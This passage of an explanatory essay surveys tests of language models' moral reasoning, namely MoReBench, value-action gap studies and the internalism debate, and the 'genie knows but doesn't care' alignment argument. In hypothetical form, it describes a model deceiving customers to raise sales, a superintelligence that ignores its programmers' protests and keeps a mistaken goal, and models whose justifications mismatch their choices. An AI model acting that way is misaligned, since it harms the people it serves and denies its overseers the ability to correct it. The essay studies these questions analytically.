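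Correlation misses such gaps because it measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If people rate three acts −2, 1 and 2, and a model rates them −4, 2 and 4, the correlation is 1 even though every one of the model's ratings is wrong. A program could still use this model to rank acts from worst to best, but it might be far too severe if it used the ratings to decide which acts deserve punishment.

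High agreement would show that a model has learned a lot about moral opinion, as the tests of Delphi and the ETHICS dataset already suggested, but not how the model reaches its verdicts. "The Ethicist" is a newspaper column, so GPT-4o may have trained on Appiah's answers to similar questions and on readers' arguments about them. This is an example of what Julia Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem* in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the problem as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

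Haas and colleagues therefore distinguish moral *performance* from moral *competence*. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that performance means producing morally appropriate answers, while competence means producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for the use of that knowledge. So a test of competence would be the closest thing to a test of moral knowledge.

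### Grading the reasons

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier tests for presenting tidy cases with the morally important facts already picked out. It proposes testing whether a model can find those facts itself, weigh them, explain why they matter, combine them into a judgment and detect when information is missing. A model that had learned only what people usually say about care homes might do well on a tidy case but fail to ask whether the father wants to move.

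The largest test of reasons so far is *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write criteria for a good analysis of 1,000 dilemmas. One dilemma is whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show they care. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, with weights from −3 for something the answer should avoid at all costs to +3 for something it must include. In words, the score is:

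`100 × (weight of the criteria handled correctly) / (weight of all the criteria)`

The score uses the absolute value of each weight, and an answer handles a negative criterion correctly by avoiding what it describes. Suppose the meal example had only four criteria: mentioning the friend's effort (+3), asking whether the food could make you ill (+2), suggesting a tactful refusal (+1), and recommending that you insult the friend (−3). An answer that omits the question about illness but handles the other three criteria correctly scores 100 × (3 + 1 + 3) / 9, or about 78.

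Chiu and colleagues applied the criteria to the "thinking traces" of 14 models. A thinking trace is the text a model produces before its final answer, though for some commercial models the researchers had only a summary of it. They used another language model to check whether each trace met each criterion. The table gives the percentage of criteria met on 500 of the dilemmas.

| What the criteria ask for | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
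|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the relevant considerations | 52.7 | 32.1 | 69.1 |
| Set out the reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 32.1 | 71.0 |
| Weigh the considerations against each other | 47.9 | 26.9 | 65.1 |
| Help the person decide what to do | 50.1 | 27.0 | 71.1 |
| Avoid harmful or illegal advice | 81.1 | 72.0 | 85.5 |

The high scores on the last row are less impressive than they look, because a trace can avoid harmful advice by containing little advice of any kind. Success in mathematics and programming did not predict success on this test. In one dilemma, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well in competitions in both subjects, missed that chess students who rely too much on an AI tutor may stop thinking for themselves and then play worse in tournaments. Cyc's builders entered plain facts of this sort by hand, and this one mattered to the moral analysis.

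The test is attractive partly because it does not reward a particular conclusion. For each of 30 dilemmas, experts wrote good analyses that reached opposite conclusions. The two groups of analyses averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that could easily be chance. These scores also show that an expert's good analysis of about 500 words can miss a lot of what another expert thought essential.

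### Were the criteria too narrow?

Zhu and Lazar argue that the low scores say more about the test than about the models. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis might include, whereas the models had to write an analysis, and a good analysis leaves things out. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, and a language model judged how much of the philosophers' lists they covered. These are some of the results, in percent:

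| Model | Coverage by its ordinary answer | Coverage by the model's own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The last two are small models that can run on a good home computer. They evidently contain knowledge of many more relevant considerations than appear in their ordinary answers.

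In another comparison, eleven models produced 5,748 criteria missing from the philosophers' lists, while the philosophers produced 2,542 missing from the models' lists. Almost two-thirds of the difference between these totals came from criteria about practical wisdom and framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion and suggesting concrete steps. The two sides were nearly equal on consequences, harms and benefits. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some philosophers would not count general advice about how to reason as a moral consideration.

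They then checked the philosophers' 11,450 criteria against MoReBench's own instructions, under which a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. They judged that 44 percent failed, often because a criterion was too specific or combined several requirements. After they rewrote the failing criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The rewritten criteria give good evidence that narrow wording had lowered the scores, but weaker evidence that models reason well about ethics. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 89.9. Perhaps basic moral analysis doesn't require a large model, but the new criteria may also have become too lenient to distinguish good reasoning from mediocre reasoning. Language models also did most of the checking. One proposed the rewrites, another reviewed them and a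 third scored the answers. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether a model reaches its judgments for the right sort of reasons.

The lists are more interesting than the scores for comparison with a knowledge base. "It matters that the food could make you ill" is a normative claim, because it presents a fact as counting for or against an act. The published samples from Cyc contain no such claims, but even a small language model can produce a page of them about a case someone has just described.

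### Changing the case

A model could produce these claims by imitating the many advice columns in its training data. One way to test for this is to alter a case and see whether the model's verdict changes when it should. UAB Reporter gives some examples from Haas and colleagues. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model's verdict should depend on the party but not the day. Haas and colleagues also recommend testing models on strange new cases that have no ready answer on the internet.

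Existing models often fail such checks. Haas and colleagues describe research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. We would not expect someone who knew that an act was wrong to change her mind because the answer format changed. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases.

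It would be much harder to argue that a model that passed was only copying. But whoever designs the test has to decide which details are morally relevant. Most people would say that a promise is relevant, while William Godwin would have considered it irrelevant. A high score would therefore show that a model's verdicts depend on the features the test's designers consider important. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes to avoid this problem by testing the structure of a model's judgments instead of comparing them with a human standard. That could reveal incoherence, although a coherent set of judgments can still be a bad one.

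The charge of "imitation" is also less damaging than it sounds, since people learn most of what they know about history from texts, and children pick up their first moral views from their parents. The charge is still serious because a model's stated reasons may have nothing to do with its verdict. Cyc explains a conclusion by printing the steps its engine used to derive it. A language model explains a verdict by generating more text, and it may produce a good explanation for a verdict it would have given regardless of those reasons.

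*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) assessed 13 models using Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment at stage 1 to universal principles at stage 6. Almost all of the models' answers used the language of stages 5 and 6, regardless of model size or dilemma, which is roughly the reverse of the pattern in people. Some models gave high-minded justifications that did not match the actions they chose. For example, a model might praise the equal worth of every person and then choose to save its owner's friend. The paper proposes a sharper test, using dilemmas in which the most high-minded wording goes with the wrong action.

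### Stated values and chosen options

Psychologists call it a value-action gap when people who say they value the environment still take unnecessary flights. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for this gap in seven language models. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work and religion, and used a list of 56 values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

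For each combination, they first asked a model how far it agreed with the value. Separately, they had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. When asked about health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini rejected the value of social power, meaning control over others, but then preferred an action that expressed it. One action they wrote for social power was choosing the whole family's doctor and making sure everyone complied.

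GPT-4o-mini had the highest alignment score, 0.56 out of 1, and GPT-3.5-turbo the lowest, 0.18. These scores make conflicts between the models' statements and choices seem more common than they were. GPT-4o-mini's statement and choice conflicted in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or about 15 percent. Its score is much lower than 0.85 because the score leaves out the many cases where the model supported the value in both its statement and its choice. Several models also matched their stated values less well in African and Asian settings. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines.

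Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared models with people using 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. Two language models wrote possible actions for each post, one for each of ten broad values, including security, tradition and benevolence. This gave 15,000 questions with four options each. Ten models answered the questions and a standard questionnaire about their values. Fifty-five Americans completed the same questionnaire and answered about 110 of the questions each, and 47 of them passed the attention checks.

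On average, the correlation between stated and chosen values was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair, while correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. In a further experiment, four models picked the option that fitted a named value 89 percent of the time. They did a little worse when told to answer as someone who strongly held that value.

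The gap may come partly from the measurements. The questionnaire measures how important security is in general, but a post about a rude flatmate may hardly involve security. The wording of the instructions also affected the models' questionnaire answers more than their choices, so the answers may have been less reliable. The models' correlation of 0.32 is hard to treat as proof that they lack moral knowledge, since the correlation for people was only 0.41.

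The word "action" also applies only loosely to what the models did. In both experiments they chose between written options, which is another way of producing text. Shen and colleagues say that they use "values" and "actions" as labels for measurements. A closer test of action would give a model control of something, such as an email account, and a reason to break a rule it had just endorsed. Huang and colleagues cite research in which models avoided open bias in their written answers but still showed bias in decisions they made as autonomous agents.

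### Knowing what is right and not caring

Suppose a better experiment found a model that labels deceiving customers as wrong in every test, but deceives them whenever this increases sales. This would raise the question of whether the model knows that deceiving them is wrong. Philosophers disagree about the same question for people.

*Internalists* hold that a sincere moral judgment motivates the person who makes it, at least to some extent. If Dana says that eating meat is wrong but orders a steak without any reluctance, they doubt that she means it. Most internalists accept that hunger can outweigh this motivation, and many make an exception for people who are depressed or irrational. *Externalists* think that judgment and motivation are separate. In their view, most people act on their moral judgments because they also want to do what is right, and someone without that desire could know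 that an act was wrong and not care.

The externalists' best example is the *amoralist*, a person who makes the same moral judgments as everyone else but is indifferent to them. The American philosopher David Brink argued in 1986 that we can easily imagine such a person, so the connection between moral judgment and motivation cannot be necessary. R. M. Hare's reply to such cases is that the amoralist uses the word "wrong" as if in quotation marks, meaning only that other people call the act wrong. In the terms used for knowledge bases, she reports a norm in words that sound like a normative claim.

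The internalists' strongest argument concerns people who change their minds. In 1994 the philosopher Michael Smith pointed out that if you convince a good person that she ought to vote for a different party, she will usually become motivated to vote for it. Internalists can explain this easily. Externalists have to say that she wants, above all, to do whatever is right. Smith thought this misdescribes good people, since they care directly about their friends and justice, not just about an abstract property called rightness. Many externalists reply that there is nothing odd about caring about both.

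Aharoni and colleagues compare language models with psychopaths, who seem to be real amoralists. GPT-4 could distinguish moral from conventional transgressions, but so can criminal psychopaths, who are said to "know the words but not the music". The comparison doesn't settle whether someone can make moral judgments without being motivated by them, because an internalist can say that psychopaths use moral words only in Hare's "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people call right or wrong.

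A household robot might have a knowledge base that contains the line "killing is wrong" and a control program that never consults it. The robot would tell someone that killing is wrong and then kill them if they were in its way. For an externalist, this behaviour doesn't count against the robot's knowing that killing is wrong, though the externalist may doubt that a robot can believe anything or that it has good grounds for the belief. For an internalist, the robot does not judge that killing is wrong, and the line is at most a record of what its builders thought.

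If a programmer added a filter that removes any action the engine can show to be wrong, the robot would act as though it cared. This would fit externalism, because the filter acts as a separate desire that the programmer can delete without changing the line in the knowledge base. An internalist might attribute the moral judgment to the whole robot, including its filter. But on that view the knowledge base alone never makes a moral judgment, however many normative claims it contains, because it doesn't cause any action by itself. Lenat's remark that Cyc has goals but doesn't "care" about things in the human sense is consistent with both views.

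How we interpret tests of the value-action gap depends on this dispute. An internalist can treat a large gap as evidence that the model never sincerely judged deception to be wrong. An externalist will conclude only that the model lacks the motivation to avoid deception, and will use other tests to find out what it knows.

### The genie that understands you

The same distinction appears in a long argument about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The argument's slogan, "the genie knows but doesn't care", comes from a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, who later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI to study the dangers of advanced AI.

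Many people thought that a superintelligent machine could not misunderstand an order such as "make people happy". If it were clever enough to be dangerous, it would know that nobody wanted a permanent drip of a pleasure drug. Bensinger agreed that it would know. His argument was about timing:

1. Programmers have to give a machine its goals before it is clever enough to work out what they mean.
2. They will probably make a mistake in describing those goals.
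3. The machine later becomes much cleverer and understands exactly what they meant.
4. But it uses its present goals to decide what to do, including whether to change its goals.
5. So it has no reason to correct the mistake.

A comment in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* describes what the people on the drip would see. The machine would listen to their protests, understand them and accept that its programmers now regretted the goal, but act no differently. Such a machine is an amoralist with excellent knowledge of human values. It resembles the robot with the unread line, except that its control program skilfully pursues a mistaken goal.

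Ten years later, GPT-4 could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's writers more optimistic. His argument concerned the problem of writing down a function that measures how good or bad any outcome is. He did not claim that the writers had expected machines to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about those values.

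According to Barnett, MIRI's writers had repeatedly presented this as hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares explained that Mickey's instruction had left out other things he cared about. GPT-4, Barnett argued, can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person, and it does so in plain English, where anybody can check it. A future version could therefore serve as the missing function. With A as the set of available actions, a control program might contain this line:

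`A′ := {a ∈ A : the language model does not call the outcome of a bad}`

This has the same form as the filter that removes lethal actions, but a language model replaces the knowledge base, so nobody has to list in advance everything that could go wrong with a cauldron. Barnett admits that somebody still has to make a powerful machine obey the line. He claims only that people once lacked an adequate function to put into it and are now close to having one.

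Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting the right values into the machine's goals. He argued that because human values are complex, few possible sets of goals would match them, and a programmer with crude tools would probably instill the wrong ones, even in a machine that predicts people's answers well.

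Barnett endorsed another commenter's summary of his rejoinder, which was that if a short line of code can tell a machine to ask GPT what is good, the target is no longer small. One critic answered that a line telling the machine to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up would be just as short, and nobody thinks this solves the problem. Barnett's defenders found the analogy unfair because a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and share its knowledge of the world.

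Barnett seems right that extracting people's moral judgments in a usable form was once an unsolved problem, and that language models have made a great deal of progress on it. One of Yudkowsky's allies conceded that the two of them had not expected machines to handle language so well so early. But the critics are right that a function can work well in conversation and still fail when a powerful program searches for the outcome with the highest score. A small example is the model trained on ETHICS, which valued winning $100,000 above winning $101,101. This error is harmless in conversation, but a machine that maximised the model's scores would choose the smaller prize, and a better search would find worse errors.

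Some participants doubted that one can neatly separate prediction from preference in a language model. One asked Yudkowsky's side how they knew that GPT-4 only predicted what people want and did not also, in some sense, want it. The models' training rewards them for giving helpful answers as well as for predicting text. Vojta Kovařík, who sided with the critics, wrote that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought it mattered more whether they would still care once they became much more powerful, or when someone tried to talk them out of it. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build models that users cannot trick into breaking their rules, even without extra filters on inputs and outputs.
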